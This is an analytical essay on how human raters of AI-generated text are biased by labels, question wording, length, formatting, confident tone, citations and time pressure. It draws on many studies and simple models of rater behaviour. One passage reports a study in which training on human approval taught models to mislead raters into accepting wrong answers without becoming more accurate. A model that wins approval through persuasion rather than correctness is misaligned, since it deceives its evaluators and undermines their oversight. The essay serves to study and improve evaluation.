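A rater may also have beliefs about who wrote a text. The simplest experiment shows people the same text under different labels. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu et al., 2024) did this with rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell human text from AI text when it was unlabeled, but they strongly preferred whatever was labeled human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

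Swapping the labels rules out quality as the explanation. If people had preferred the human writing for its own merits, they would still have preferred it when it was labeled as AI-generated.

Such a preference can come from admiring humans or from disliking AI. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) compared people's ratings of advertising and campaign texts with and without knowledge of how the texts were produced. Knowing that a human expert was responsible raised the ratings of the human texts, but knowing that AI was responsible did not lower the ratings of the AI texts much. The direction may change as people get used to AI, so a 2023 result is a poor guide to the size of the effect now.

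Knowing that a doctor wrote a piece of medical advice helps raters judge whether it is true, but should not affect how they rate its clarity. A model's name is a special case because the model's reputation may come partly from its past leaderboard rankings. Raters who use the name as evidence would then be feeding those rankings back into new ones.

Blinding, or hiding which model wrote each answer, prevents this bias as long as raters can't guess the model. Arena removes names, but someone who uses one assistant every day may recognise its favourite phrases or layout. A wrong guess can also change the vote, because the rater responds to the model she thinks she is reading. A designer can test the blinding by asking raters, after they vote, which model they think wrote each answer. If they do no better than chance, the blinding has hidden the true author, though guesses may still have affected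 individual votes.

Blinding also has to hide from participants which result the researcher hopes for. *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?* (Schoch, Yang and Ji, 2020) describes an experiment in which people compared two pieces of technology, knowing that the interviewer had developed one of them. They tended to say they preferred the interviewer's, even when it was worse. Psychologists call such hints about what a researcher hopes to find demand characteristics. The participants may have been polite rather than mistaken, but the recorded preference would be equally misleading.

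### Leading questions

A researcher can also reveal the result they hope for through the wording of a question. In their classic framing experiments, Tversky and Kahneman gave people the same options worded as gains or as losses and found that the wording changed people's choices. Leading questions differ slightly because they add information. A rater who reads "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" learns that the researcher probably considers A more fluent. If she can't see a difference, she may understandably choose A, but her vote then reflects only what the researcher expected.

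Schoch and colleagues give this question as one of three invented examples of how a study could favour the researcher's own model. In the second, the instructions define formal writing by a habit of that model, such as ending every sentence with a full stop. In the third, the researcher has spent months reading the model's output and unknowingly picks sample answers that resemble it. Randomly assigning the models to A and B solves only the first problem.

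| Wording or instruction | What it favours | Does random assignment to A and B help? |
|---|---|---|
| "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" | Whichever text is in position A | Yes, over many votes |
| A definition of "formal" based on full stops | The model that always uses full stops | No |
| Sample answers that resemble one model's output | The model they resemble | No |

Suppose two models are equally good, 10% of raters always follow the hint, and the rest split evenly. If the new model is always A, the leading question gives it 55% of the votes. With random assignment, each model gets 50% on average, although the votes of the raters who follow the hint provide no information about quality. If the same 10% instead follow the definition based on full stops, the model that uses full stops gets 55% whether it is A or B.

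The second example may not be a bias. If a law firm wants letters without exclamation marks, the definition is part of the task. The definition is suspicious here because the researcher wrote it after seeing how her model behaves. She could write the instructions before looking at any output, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the models to choose the samples.

Readers can rarely check for any of this. Schoch and colleagues took a random sample of 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of these, 51 included human evaluation, but only 8 of those (16%) reported the wording of the questions. The other 43 didn't necessarily use leading questions, and Schoch and colleagues didn't test how much wording changes votes. The sample is also several years old.

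Schoch and colleagues suggest being sceptical of results when the question wording is unreported, and publishing a "human evaluation statement" with every study. The statement would include the exact questions and scales, the order of presentation, the number of questions per rater, the definition of each quality, and how the researchers recruited and paid the raters. With this, another team could run the same comparison with a neutral question, such as how the two sentences compare in fluency, and measure how much the results differ.

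## Judging text one cannot check

A neutrally worded question doesn't help a rater who can't tell which answer is right. Suppose a tenant in Ohio asks two chatbots how long her landlord has to return her deposit. One says "30 days" in a single plain sentence. The other says 45 days in a confident, tidy list with a link at the end. Ohio law allows 30 days, but the tenant doesn't know that. She can see which answer looks more professional, so she may vote on that basis instead.

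Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution: people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. The easier question can still be a useful guide. Suppose a rater can judge a share k of her pairs on their merits. In the rest, she follows a cue, such as tone, that points to the better answer with probability v. Then

P(correct vote) = k + (1 − k) × v

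If v is above one half, following the cue beats guessing at random. But the less she understands, the smaller k becomes, and the more her votes depend on the cue. If such biases come from a lack of understanding, style should influence lay raters more than people who know the subject.

### Fluency and the halo effect

In laboratory experiments, processing fluency, or ease of reading, affects whether people believe a claim. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often. Elangovan and colleagues cite a similar finding that a claim can seem truer when it comes from a native speaker than from someone with a foreign accent.

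The halo effect is the tendency for an impression of one quality to influence ratings of another. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version liked his appearance and accent better. Elangovan and colleagues worry that smooth prose raises ratings of accuracy in the same way. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 measured factual correctness and completeness on Likert scales, which record a rater's impression. Those nine papers may still have reached the right conclusions, because a specialist who knows the right treatment can use such a scale accurately.

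Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found what looks like a halo effect in ratings of AI-generated text. Paid workers checked pairs of answers for ten kinds of error, including repetition, irrelevance and false claims. In some pairs, one answer belonged to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to contain false claims, and workers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked the misplaced answers more often as factually wrong and as self-contradictory, but not more often as repetitive or badly formatted.

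This pattern fits substitution, because noticing repetition is easier than checking facts. But the workers may have understood "factually incorrect" differently. If a description of a kettle appears under a request about a tent, it is natural to call it wrong, whatever the instructions say.

Ease of reading seems to matter little in votes between two chatbots. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena, and found that readability scores added little to its predictions of which chatbot would win. This is compatible with the laboratory results, because nearly all current models write fluently, and a halo effect that raises both answers equally can't change a vote between them. It can still inflate a score on a five-point scale, so fluency is probably a bigger problem for the medical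 papers than for a leaderboard.

### Long wrong answers against short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, directly compared the effects of factual accuracy and length. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve versions each. Some versions were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. Wu and Aji edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the errors they wanted.

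The judges were 377 paid workers and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts. They compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into ratings on Arena's scale, where every version starts at 1000.

| Version | Words | Paid workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct | 50 | 970 | 1029 |
| About three major factual errors | 100 | 1025 | 892 |
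| About three major factual errors | 50 | 937 | 832 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 100 | 1015 | 1108 |

The paid workers rated the long, badly wrong answers 55 points higher than the short, correct ones. At that gap, the wrong answer should win about 58% of the time. The experts rated the short, correct answers higher. They also strongly preferred ungrammatical but true answers to polished false ones, while the paid workers rated the two almost equally.

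The "lack of understanding" category predicts the difference between the groups, but understanding may not be the cause. One of the badly wrong answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. A reader can doubt that advice without a master's degree. The experts' degrees concerned their command of English, and Wu and Aji had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. The paid workers probably read less carefully, even though they had to wait 20 seconds before submitting.

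Careless reading can't explain the whole result, however. Random votes pull all ratings towards 1000, which may be why the paid workers' ratings are so close together, but they can't push a wrong answer above a right one. That happens only if raters prefer something about the wrong answer, which here is its length. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since 50 words can be too few for a useful answer, and the experts also preferred long correct answers to short correct ones.

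The expert ratings are less precise than they appear in the table. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so each version appeared about 33 times and its rating has a standard error of roughly 60 points. The 270-point gap between correct and badly wrong long answers is large enough to trust, but the 137-point gap between short correct answers and long wrong ones is only suggestive.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, so that a good impression of one would not determine their ratings of the others. This improved GPT-4's judgments but not those of the paid workers, who gave short correct answers 963 points for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. A separate question about accuracy lets raters record what they have checked, but it doesn't make them check.

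### What votes on real questions reward

In an informal analysis of about 98,000 Arena votes, Liu (2026) gave a statistical model eleven features of style, such as word count and bold text, but no information about what the answers meant. The model scored a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss about 66% of the time (AUC 0.656), compared with 50% for guessing.

This could mean that voters like long, well-formatted answers, or that better models write them. To separate the two, Liu looked only at models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The AUC fell to 0.585, while knowing which models were competing gave only 0.53. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, but an AUC of 0.585 is weak evidence for that, since 0.5 is chance.

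Comparing evenly matched models also leaves most of the problem unsolved. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used a language model to score about 257,000 Arena answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Differences between models accounted for only 9% of the variation in these scores, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Two evenly matched models can therefore give answers of very different accuracy to the same prompt, and the more accurate answer may also be longer or better organised.

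Fradkin and colleagues used these scores to estimate how much accuracy counts when style stays the same, and vice versa. The figures below are for a voter with average tastes.

| Comparison between otherwise similar answers | Expected win rate of the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer against average length | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 against accuracy of 7 | 57% |
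| With a table against without one | 54% |

Voters clearly penalize bad errors, but they favor a long answer over one of average length more strongly than they favor a perfect answer over a slightly flawed one. One would expect this if people notice glaring mistakes but judge by appearance when the mistakes are subtle.

Another possible explanation is measurement error, since noisy accuracy scores would make accuracy seem to matter less than it does. The scores come from a model, and a second model often scored answers in the middle of the scale differently. The same caution applies to the estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. The statistical model didn't allow for users who prefer inaccurate answers. Without that restriction, the data fit equally well with 10% of users mildly preferring them, which seems more likely to reflect bad scoring than a real preference.

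The estimates also show real differences in taste. Although tables help on average, 42% of users prefer an answer without one, and 46% dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, but the preference for length depends on the question. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of votes on models that can search the web, found that length affected votes less than half as much for simple factual questions as for questions overall.

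Bold text had the most stable effect of any formatting in the French votes. After Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for length, vocabulary, other formatting and the model that wrote the answer, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. It would win about 53% of the time in an otherwise even contest. Vocabulary variety had a larger effect, at 17% higher odds. But long answers usually contain more lists and bold text, so the data can't cleanly separate their effects.

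In the French data, bold text raised the odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% in longer conversations. Raters may need such cues less once they have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. However, users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from those who vote at once. The effect of bold text was also largest for politics, law and health, where many people would struggle to check an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this ranking of topics because some groups were small.

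They point out that settling whether formatting is a bias or a part of quality would require an experiment in which a site randomly changes the formatting of an answer but not the words. Style control, which *RSI Arena* (2026) describes as the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, removes the effect of style from the ranking but does not settle that question.

Researchers who ask people what they value can overlook length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other feature, even after accounting for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. The survey of participants' priorities did not cover length.

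### A confident tone

Assertiveness is how sure a text sounds. It differs from fluency, since "I'm not certain, but I think it's 30 days" is just as easy to read as "It's 30 days". Hosking and colleagues varied assertiveness by adding hidden instructions to the prompt for the model to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Paid workers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves.

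| Tone requested | Answers in which workers found a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. For every assertive answer the workers marked as wrong, the researchers' error rate implies about eleven wrong answers. For cautious answers, the ratio is less than two.

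The instructions changed the answers' length and content as well as their tone. Cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. The sample was also small, with about 60 answers per style, so 24.6% is only about 14 answers. The researchers knew their hypothesis and could recognize the tone of the answers they were checking. They put "experts" in quotation marks when describing themselves and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

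These problems mainly affect the right-hand column. Even assuming that all three styles contained equally many errors, the workers reported three times as many in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. They may have treated a phrase like "I don't know much about this" as a reason to look harder for errors, or as an error in itself.

Trusting a confident person often makes sense, because people who bluff too often lose their reputation. It makes less sense with language models. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's explanations sounded and the model's internal certainty. A tone so weakly related to certainty is probably a poor guide to whether the model is right, though the link may be stronger in newer models.

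Tone affects Arena votes much less than it affects the search for errors. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a tentatively worded answer wins about 47.5% of the time against a similar answer without tentative wording. They hold accuracy constant but don't ask voters about it, so voters could still overestimate the confident answer's accuracy.

### Citations and authority

A citation suggests that a reliable source supports a claim, even if the rater never opens the link. Search Arena approximates the test proposed earlier, in which unrelated links replace the real ones. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare claims with their cited web pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim were associated with winning votes (a coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost as strong an association (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had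 no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. They may be right, but their analysis is correlational, as they acknowledge, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more claims or draw on a wider search. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related topic or supported a slightly different claim from the one in the answer, so they might still help the person who asked.

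In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some saw valid links, which were the top search results for the answer, and others saw random links taken from other participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more. Ding and colleagues report that this held even when the links were random, though random links increased trust less than valid ones. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

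Participants saw only numbers such as [1] and had to hover over them to see the address, which they did for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. The difference between valid and random links is therefore puzzling, because the two looked identical to anyone who didn't check. However, 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one, and anyone who found an absurd link may have distrusted all the later answers. The difference could also be due to chance. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treats about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so it exaggerates how certain the result is.

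The participants who ignored the links could have checked them, so lack of understanding doesn't fully explain their trust. They may have inferred, reasonably, that a system that shows its sources is more trustworthy, but that inference fails when a program attaches links automatically.

Ding's participants rated one answer at a time. In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Chen and colleagues gave human and model judges the same altered answers, so the two can be compared directly. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists their study among the sources of the terms "beauty bias" and "authority bias" (the influence of authoritative references).

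### Other people's judgments

Eickhoff's workers followed invented vote counts, but they were paid by the label and had little reason to care. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found a similar effect among unpaid readers of a news site. They gave each of a random set of comments one upvote as soon as it was posted. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and final scores rose by 25% on average. An initial downvote had no lasting effect because later readers corrected it.

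Random assignment means that better comments can't explain the difference. Still, whether a comment deserves an upvote is largely a matter of taste, and there were no correct answers to show that the herd was wrong. If readers resist unfair criticism but go along with unfair praise, errors in visible votes won't cancel out, which also matters for designers.

People may rely more on another judge when they know less themselves. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test with experts whose scores for research reports had differed sharply from a model's. After reading the model's reasoning, the experts could keep their own judgment, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the topic was further from their specialty, which fits the prediction. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the same kind of judgment at different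 levels of knowledge, but it covered only ten questions per group. Because the experts saw the model's reasons as well as its verdict, those who switched may have learned from a good explanation rather than deferred to the model, and their final choices don't show which.

### Experts, lay raters and models that know more

Experts don't always agree with each other or with non-experts. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compared judgments of whether later research had substantially resolved a question in astronomy. A non-expert and a professional annotation team agreed at only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance. Confidence was not a sign of reliability either, as agreement with a model judge was 0.11 on the 31 items where a rater felt surest. The domain expert agreed with the models more than the non-expert did.

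The paper attributes the low agreement partly to the instructions, which didn't specify how sceptical a rater should be before calling a question resolved. An expert and a beginner could therefore disagree even if they understood the evidence equally well, so low agreement is weak evidence of ignorance.

A researcher needs questions with a hidden answer key to test whether raters can judge a model that knows more than they do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Raters judged models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems, before and after the models were trained on human approval. The training made raters accept wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs, without making the models more accurate at these tasks.

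The raters had only a few minutes per answer and might have caught more errors with more time. Their failure still suggests that persuasiveness, like length, becomes a less reliable cue once training rewards it. In the formula at the start of this section, v fell while k stayed low.

In some fields, raters know more than models. *EuroExec* (2026) describes an evaluation of six leading models on 413 business decisions, in which the best models solved only about half of the questions and human experts solved over 90%. Style may impress even raters with that much knowledge. They gave the top model, Claude Fable 5, an average of 4.14 out of 5, although its answers met only 61.9% of the items on a checklist.

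This may be a halo effect, but the two scales don't have to match. Some checklist items probably matter less than others, and an answer can be very good without covering all of them. The four models with published scores on both measures also ranked in the same order on each (Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2), so a general impression was enough to rank them, even if it overstated how complete their answers were.

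### Checking one fact at a time

Elangovan and colleagues recommend having raters check single facts. A designer first splits the answer into atomic facts, which are claims small enough to be either true or false. The tenant's second answer might yield three: a landlord has 45 days, the period starts when the tenant moves out, and the tenant can sue if the landlord misses the deadline. A rater looks up each claim, and a program adds up the results. A confident tone or a neat list is less likely to influence a judgment about a single number.

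In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues applied this method to biographies written by language models. Annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia and agreed with each other on roughly nine in ten. ChatGPT's biographies read smoothly, but Wikipedia supported only 58% of their facts. The study shows that people can apply the method consistently, but it doesn't show how much the method reduces the halo effect, because no comparison group rated the same biographies as a whole.

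Hosking and colleagues' results suggest why splitting an answer into claims matters. Their workers had a separate yes-or-no question about factual errors and instructions to use Wikipedia or Google. Even among answers generated without any instruction about tone, the workers found errors in 4.3%, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. A rater asked about the whole answer can stop after checking the claim that interests her, or check none, whereas a rater given a list has to mark each claim, although she can still tick every box without checking if she is in a hurry.

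Splitting helps the tenant because she can look up "a landlord in Ohio has 45 days." It helps much less when no accessible source covers the claim, as with a forecast or a new legal argument, because she would again have to go by how plausible it sounds.

The way the results are combined can also create a new bias. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes three claims, all true. The second scores higher on the share of true claims, 100% to 90%, but the first contains three times as many true claims. If the score instead counts how many facts from a reference answer appear, as in the method for summaries that Elangovan and colleagues describe, false additions don't lower it. Under both scores, a wrong dose of medicine counts the same as a misspelled street name unless someone assigns weights.

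An answer can also mislead without containing a false claim. It might tell the tenant, correctly, that her landlord has 30 days and that she can claim extra damages if he wrongly keeps her money. But it might omit that in Ohio she loses the right to those damages if she hasn't given him her new address in writing. A checker who sees only the claims in the answer would find no errors. Someone who knows the law has to add the missing point to the list of claims to catch the omission. Elangovan and colleagues mention a related limit, which is that nobody can judge whether a text is coherent from its separate facts.

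Careful checking takes a lot of time. The evaluation in *EuroExec* took more than 4,000 hours of expert time, or about ten hours per question across six models and three methods of scoring. A volunteer on Arena won't check that carefully for a question about a deposit. She could check only the one claim on which the two answers disagree, the number of days. That would usually be enough to choose between them, though it would miss any mistake that both models made.

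## Time pressure and the need to decide

The volunteer who asks Arena about her deposit has no deadline. Before voting, she could check the number of days, but she may choose to vote after ten seconds instead. A paid worker with a countdown on her screen may vote just as quickly, but a longer deadline would help only the worker. The four-source scheme puts both votes under the need to judge quickly, a category that covers at least four different conditions.

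| Condition | Why the rater decides early or arbitrarily | What might change it |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline | The text disappears or the task ends | More time |
| Pay per item | Every extra minute lowers her hourly wage | Hourly pay |
| Lack of interest | She doesn't care which answer wins | Questions she wants answered |
| A forced choice | She has to pick a winner even if she sees no difference | A tie button |

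The last condition isn't haste at all, because a rater who sees no difference after an hour still has to vote for something.

Designers often think in hourly rates, so they can easily overlook pay per item as a source of time pressure. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (2022), a study of ways to evaluate chatbots, evaluators received a fixed sum per conversation, at an estimated rate of $20 an hour. An evaluator who worked twice as fast as expected would have earned $40 an hour. For *Crowd Worker Strategies in Relevance Judgment Tasks*, Han, Maddalena and colleagues interviewed experienced crowd workers and recorded their clicks and keystrokes. The workers often used shortcuts that can raise their hourly wage. Some of these are harmless, such as keyboard shortcuts, which save time on clicking rather than reading. Skipping the second half of a text would save more time but make the judgment less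 reliable.

### Satisficing

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing for taking the first acceptable option. Keane, O'Brien and Smyth found that people searching for a simple fact, such as who invented the Java programming language, tended to click the first result with a credible answer. Azzopardi points out that it isn't clear what a better result would have been, since any page with the right name completes the task.

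Satisficing does more harm when the task is to find the better of two answers. Suppose two models are equally good, and 80% of their answers are acceptable. A satisficing rater reads the answer on the left first and votes for it 80% of the time without reading the other. Otherwise she reads the answer on the right and votes for it if it is acceptable (16%), or picks at random if neither is (4%). The answer on the left gets 82% of her votes. If both models improve until 95% of their answers are acceptable, the answer on the left gets about 95%.

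Her votes therefore become less informative as models improve, even if her habits stay the same.

### How haste enlarges a bias

Psychologists usually explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a rater gathers noisy evidence about which answer is better, and her running total moves up and down between two thresholds. She votes for the left answer when the total reaches +a and for the right one when it reaches −a. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards +a, so it is large when she strongly prefers the left answer and zero when she has no preference. If she starts at zero, then

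P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with 2av in place of the difference in strength. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the threshold as a measure of a person's caution. People with a high threshold decide slowly and consistently. Haste lowers the threshold, so the rater votes on less evidence and chance affects her vote more.

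Now suppose she leans towards the left answer before reading anything, so her total starts at z instead of zero. If the answers are equally good, the evidence pushes her neither way on average, so her average final position must equal her starting position:

P(left) × a − (1 − P(left)) × a = z

Solving this gives P(left) = (z + a)/2a. With z = 0.3, she picks the left answer 65% of the time if her threshold a is 1, but only 57.5% of the time if it is 2. The same lean has twice the effect on a hurried rater, who uses the lower threshold. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 also increases the average decision time, a² − z², from 0.91 to 3.91 units.

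The lean also matters when one answer really is better. The last two columns assume a drift of 0.5 towards the better answer.

| Rater | Picks left when the answers are equal | Correct when left is better | Correct when right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (a = 1) | 65% | 84.1% | 58.2% |
| Careful (a = 2) | 57.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% |

The hurried rater's accuracy varies by 26 points depending on which side the better answer appears, compared with 8 points for the careful rater. Haste increases the effect of an existing lean toward one side. If neither rater started with that lean, the hurried one would still make more mistakes, but they would be spread evenly between the two sides.

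More time doesn't reduce every bias. A rater may treat length itself as evidence for the longer answer. Suppose this adds a drift of 0.2 towards the longer answer when two answers are equally good. She then picks it 60% of the time with a threshold of 1, and 69% of the time with a threshold of 2. The higher threshold makes her apply a bad rule more consistently. Giving raters more time may therefore weaken a preference for the answer on the left but strengthen a preference for padding.

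Voting times can help distinguish a biased starting point from misread evidence. A rater who starts closer to one threshold reaches it sooner, so her votes for that side should be faster. If she starts at zero and misreads the evidence, the model predicts that votes for both sides take equally long on average. In Copilot Arena, votes for the top completion were quicker, which fits a starting point closer to that side, but satisficing would produce the same pattern.

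The model fits quick choices better than long reading tasks. It assumes that evidence about both options arrives steadily, but someone reading two long answers may spend the first few minutes learning about only one. The percentages above therefore show how haste and bias can interact, but they don't measure how large the effect is on a real site.

### Deadlines that seemed to help

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that time limits raised accuracy, the opposite of what we would expect if haste causes errors. Workers from the United States and India judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, much as Eickhoff's workers did. The researchers combined the workers' votes on each document and compared the results with expert labels on a four-level scale. In the table, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

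| Time with the document | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| At most 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| At most 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Maddalena and colleagues conclude that time limits improve judgments and that 25 to 30 seconds is best. However, deadlines that let workers vote as soon as they liked changed little. The clear improvement, among the American workers, came when the document stayed on screen for exactly 30 seconds and nobody could vote earlier. Without any limit, the median worker had taken 13 seconds, so the 30-second rule made most people take longer than they otherwise would have. The improvement may come from that wait rather than from a deadline.

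The best duration is also uncertain. Agreement among American workers was 0.60 at 21.5 seconds, 0.54 at 25, 0.61 at 30 and 0.48 at 50. Part of the drop at 50 seconds may come from using fewer workers. The researchers kept the total viewing time per document constant, so they used five workers at 30 seconds but only three at 50. When they used three workers at every duration, quality roughly levelled off after 30 seconds.

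In a separate experiment, documents disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, though workers could still vote afterwards. The shortest limit reduced agreement among the American workers, which was 0.52 at 15 seconds and 0.39 at 3. Workers always saw the 3-second documents last, so tiredness may have contributed, but they had also had the most practice by then.

A person can often tell within 30 seconds whether a news story is about a given topic, but checking an argument against a long text takes longer. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes to judge each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten minutes to judge each program. Training the models raised the raters' error rate on programs from 31.3% to 45.7%. On passages, it raised the error rate from 42.9% to 58.5% with one reward signal and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another.

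The time limits were the same before and after training, so time pressure alone can't explain the increase, though it may explain part of the high starting level. A typical adult, reading 240 words a minute, needs about 15 minutes to read such a passage once. But no group worked without a limit, so the study can't show how many of these errors more time would have prevented.

### Raters who finish early

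There is little public data on how long raters spend on long answers. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that the standard datasets for training models on human preferences do not record response times. At 240 words a minute, reading two 800-word answers in full takes nearly seven minutes. Wen and colleagues suggest that anonymous volunteers often spend very little time on an evaluation, perhaps a minute, which would be enough to read about 15% of the text. That may be enough if one answer is obviously wrong from its first sentence, but not if the mistake is near the end.

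In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, Santhanam and Shaikh (2019) tested four ways of rating chatbot replies, with 40 workers each. They report in their results section that workers who took less time than average agreed more in three of the four designs, although their abstract suggests that taking more time improves agreement. The difference was largest in a design where workers scored replies against a reference whose score varied, with agreement on readability at 0.81 among the faster workers and 0.51 among the slower ones. Results were mixed on the ordinary rating scale.

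The faster groups were also larger, with 24 or 25 workers against 15 or 16, and some versions of the agreement measure rise automatically with group size. Even if the difference is real, high agreement doesn't show that the faster workers were more accurate.

The later study by Santhanam and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that haste increases bias. Some workers in it saw a reference reply worth 100 points. When both questions shared a screen, the reference raised the average rating from 39.7 to 72.4 among slower workers, but only from 71.2 to 73.5 among faster ones. Perhaps only the slower workers read the reference. However, these groups had only 7 to 11 people, and two of the paper's tables give different counts of fast and slow workers among those who saw no reference.

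People also choose their own speed in such studies. A slow worker may be careful, confused or taking a break, so comparing fast and slow workers doesn't show what would happen if the study's designer slowed the fast ones down.

### Reading a quick vote as a strong preference

Some researchers want to use voting times to measure how strongly people prefer the winning answer. A vote reveals only the direction of a preference, and even many votes reveal little about its strength once nearly everybody agrees. In the drift-diffusion model, a stronger preference leads to a quicker decision. Li and colleagues use this relation to estimate strength:

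v / a = average vote / average decision time

A vote counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, so the estimated preference is strongest when people choose consistently and fast. In simulations based on three sets of real choices, adding response times helped a program find the best option with fewer errors, mainly when preferences were strong.

Later work applies the idea to training language models. Sawarni and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use decision times when learning a reward model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses these times to adapt to raters whose preferences are new to the program. Echenique and colleagues use decision times to estimate a population's average preference when its members disagree.

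For example, suppose 60 people prefer answer A with a drift of 1 and 40 prefer B with a drift of 2. With a threshold of 1, A wins about 54% of the votes. But the average drift is 0.2 in favour of B, because B's supporters care twice as much. This can't be seen from the votes alone, but B's supporters also vote faster. Echenique and colleagues prove that their method recovers the average drift as the amount of data grows, even if each person votes only once. They tested it on simulated data and on choices about receiving money now or later, not on votes about text.

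Their main proof assumes that all raters share the same threshold, but haste would break that assumption. A hurried rater with a threshold of 0.5 and no preference votes after 0.25 units of time on average. A careful rater with a threshold of 1 votes that quickly only if her drift is about 4, which means she picks her preferred answer more than 99.9% of the time. A program that assumes equal thresholds will therefore estimate a very strong preference for the hurried rater, who has none, and bored or underpaid raters would then have the most influence on the result.

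*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by comparing response times only between votes by the same worker. In simulations, this method matched the usual one with 61% to 83% of the data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI-written answers, response time was "not a useful signal" of how strong a preference was. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked better, and using it raised the trained model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points.

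Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the MultiPref times were too noisy, because workers also had to explain their choices and answer other questions. Reading time may be another reason, since a rater can take five minutes over a pair because the answers are long, even if she strongly prefers one. Until a study with a simpler task shows otherwise, a fast vote on a long text is weak evidence of a strong preference.

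### Fewer options and too much confidence

People under time pressure may be happier with fewer options. In *When More Is Less* (Oulasvirta, Hukkinen and Schwartz, 2009), 24 people had 30 seconds to choose the best search result from a page of either 6 or 24 results. With 6 results, people were more satisfied with their choice and more confident that it was correct.

The deadline seems to matter. *Choice overload in search engine use?* (Chiravirakul and Payne, 2014) also compared six results with twenty-four, in three experiments. In the last one, people with no time limit were more satisfied after choosing from the larger set, while the smaller set did relatively better under tighter limits. Azzopardi adds that the original study is limited because it compared only two page sizes and had participants choose exactly one result, whereas ordinary searchers can open several pages.

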